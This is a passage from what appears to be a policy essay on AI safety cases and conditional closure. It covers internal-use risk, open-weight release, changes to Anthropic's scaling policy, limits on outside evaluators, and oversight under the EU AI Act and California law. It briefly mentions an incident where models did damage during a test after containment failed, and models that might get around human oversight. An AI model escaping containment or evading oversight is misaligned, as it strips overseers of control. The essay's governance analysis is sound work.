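| Published weights | Stop distributing them | Copies that other people hold |

Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic's 2025 framework because it set standards for security and deployment but not for training. The Hugging Face incident has since shown that models can do damage during a test, without being released. When OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security rules, it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments. This allowed it to keep gathering the evidence needed to resolve the open questions. It also added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. These measures reduce the risk while those questions remain open, but they depend on containment, which failed in July.

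Damage from internal use can be hard to trace. Suppose a company uses a model for two months while an issue in its safety case is conditionally closed, and the promised evidence then turns out to be unfavorable. By then, the model may have written thousands of lines of code and helped prepare the training data for its successor. Withdrawing the model would not remove that work. The company should therefore record what the model contributed to, so that reopening the issue also means reviewing all of that work.

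Conditional closure is least workable when a developer publishes a model's weights. Buhl and colleagues count both publishing the weights and offering a model through a company's own servers as deployment, but a reviewer can enforce an interim measure only while the model stays on the company's servers. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can reimpose a restriction if a test result is late. Any significant issue that needs an enforceable condition therefore has to close before publication. A developer could offer the model through its servers for several months first and treat publication as the hold point. It would also have to test versions that skilled users had retrained because, as Collman and colleagues stress, a model's measured performance is only a lower bound on what later users can get out of it.

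The strongest defence of going ahead in an unsafe interval is that society learns to use new technology partly by making mistakes and recovering from them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this argument for many uses of AI, but not where the harm would be irreversible or very serious for society. For those uses, they suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses early enough to impose controls. In a conditional closure, a near miss would be one of the results that reopen the issue.

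### Can anyone but the developer refuse?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if it could not provide the protections a model required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By March 2025 Anthropic had removed a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause in the third version of the policy. Firstpost reports that the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

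Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had specifically said it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably committed itself. The change has some merit, because one company's pause may do little for safety if its rivals carry on, and a promise that a company doesn't expect to keep is worse than none. But his defence is also a concession that the old policy never gave anyone else the power to refuse. A reviewer who had closed an issue in 2025 because Anthropic would pause if the safeguards fell short would have had to reopen it in 2026.

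Anthropic publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals in place of the pledge. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of the goals, including a report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The roadmap works somewhat like an issue register, but missing a goal does not oblige the company to stop anything.

Outside evaluators have even less power. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

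**What the law adds**

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For the most capable models, it can demand information, run evaluations itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

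One provision of the Act comes close to conditional closure. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Unlike DOE's agreements at Yucca Mountain, these commitments would carry a penalty if broken. They would concern safeguards more than missing evidence, though a commitment could include both.

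The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so it creates no hold point. The Commission would usually have to act after a model was on the market. By then, Justice Douglas's worry about momentum would apply to customers as well as to the money invested. The Commission's authority over a model that an American company uses only internally is also doubtful.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore enforce the conditions a developer sets for itself, but cannot set them. The developer may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its practices align with the Californian law and the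 EU's code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

An earlier draft of the California bill would have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before it passed. A state law that requires audits makes it harder for a developer to hide a broken promise. Unless the law also bars release after a bad audit, the auditor has better access than METR but, like METR, cannot stop a release.

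| | Can an outsider impose a condition? | Can an outsider enforce one? |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | No | No |
| Evaluation by agreement with the developer | No | No, but the evaluator may be able to publicise a breach |
| State audit requirement | Not without a further power | Only if the law attaches a consequence to a bad audit |
| California's law | No | Yes, if the developer has put the condition in its published framework |
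| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, through fines, restrictions or withdrawal |

Where nobody can refuse to let the developer continue, automatic expiry is a partial substitute, because the developer must then act to continue. Expiry is easy to arrange for a model on the developer's own servers, where an access key can be set to stop working on a given date. But experience with European medicines gives little reason to expect that expiry alone will make evidence arrive on time, and a developer that holds the key can always renew it.

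A customer is sometimes in a better position to refuse. RobotCorp, the fictional company in Barrett and colleagues' trial, could decline to use a coding agent regardless of what its developer thought of the evidence. A contract could end the agent's access on the day the promised tests were due, without a regulator's involvement. The customer's ability to refuse protects people outside the company only to the extent that the customer cares about them or would be liable for harming them.

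### Do safety cases suit AI at all?

Some critics would say that safety cases are the wrong tool, even with these repairs. Feakins and colleagues discuss two of their arguments. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they distort how people think about the evidence) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues object that under a 1997 British military standard, evaluators need only confirm one compelling case, after which "testing can stop".

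Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms fit the AI versions better than the original method, which does not stop at release. They think Bowen and colleagues have misread the military requirements. This is a good answer about the method as its designers intended it, but the critics may still be right about how organisations use it. The Nimrod's safety case belonged to the same ministry, and the people responsible for it stopped once they had a document that looked complete.

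Under Greenblatt's alternative, developers would still need conditional closure but would no longer document it. A developer with extensive evidence still has to decide whether to release the model before the last experiment finishes. If it releases the model without recording which results are outstanding, nobody can tell later whether they arrived.

Collman and colleagues argue that closing identified issues one by one reveals little about the total risk, which includes dangers that nobody has identified. This criticism is harder to answer. They want developers to put numbers on their uncertainty, even if the numbers are guesses, largely so that outsiders can criticise them. They accept that outsiders would call any figure wrong.

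Reviewers could apply a modest version of this to conditional closure. Each time they close an issue conditionally, they would record how likely they think the promised evidence is to arrive on time and meet the criterion. If they give 50 closures a 90 per cent chance each, about 45 should succeed. If only 30 do, the reviewers are overconfident and should demand more before closing the next one. NRC staff never had this check at Yucca Mountain, where the definitions used only the word "likely" and the outcomes took years to learn. Reviewers of AI safety cases who close dozens of sub-issues a year, with due dates a few months away, could find out much sooner how good their judgement is.
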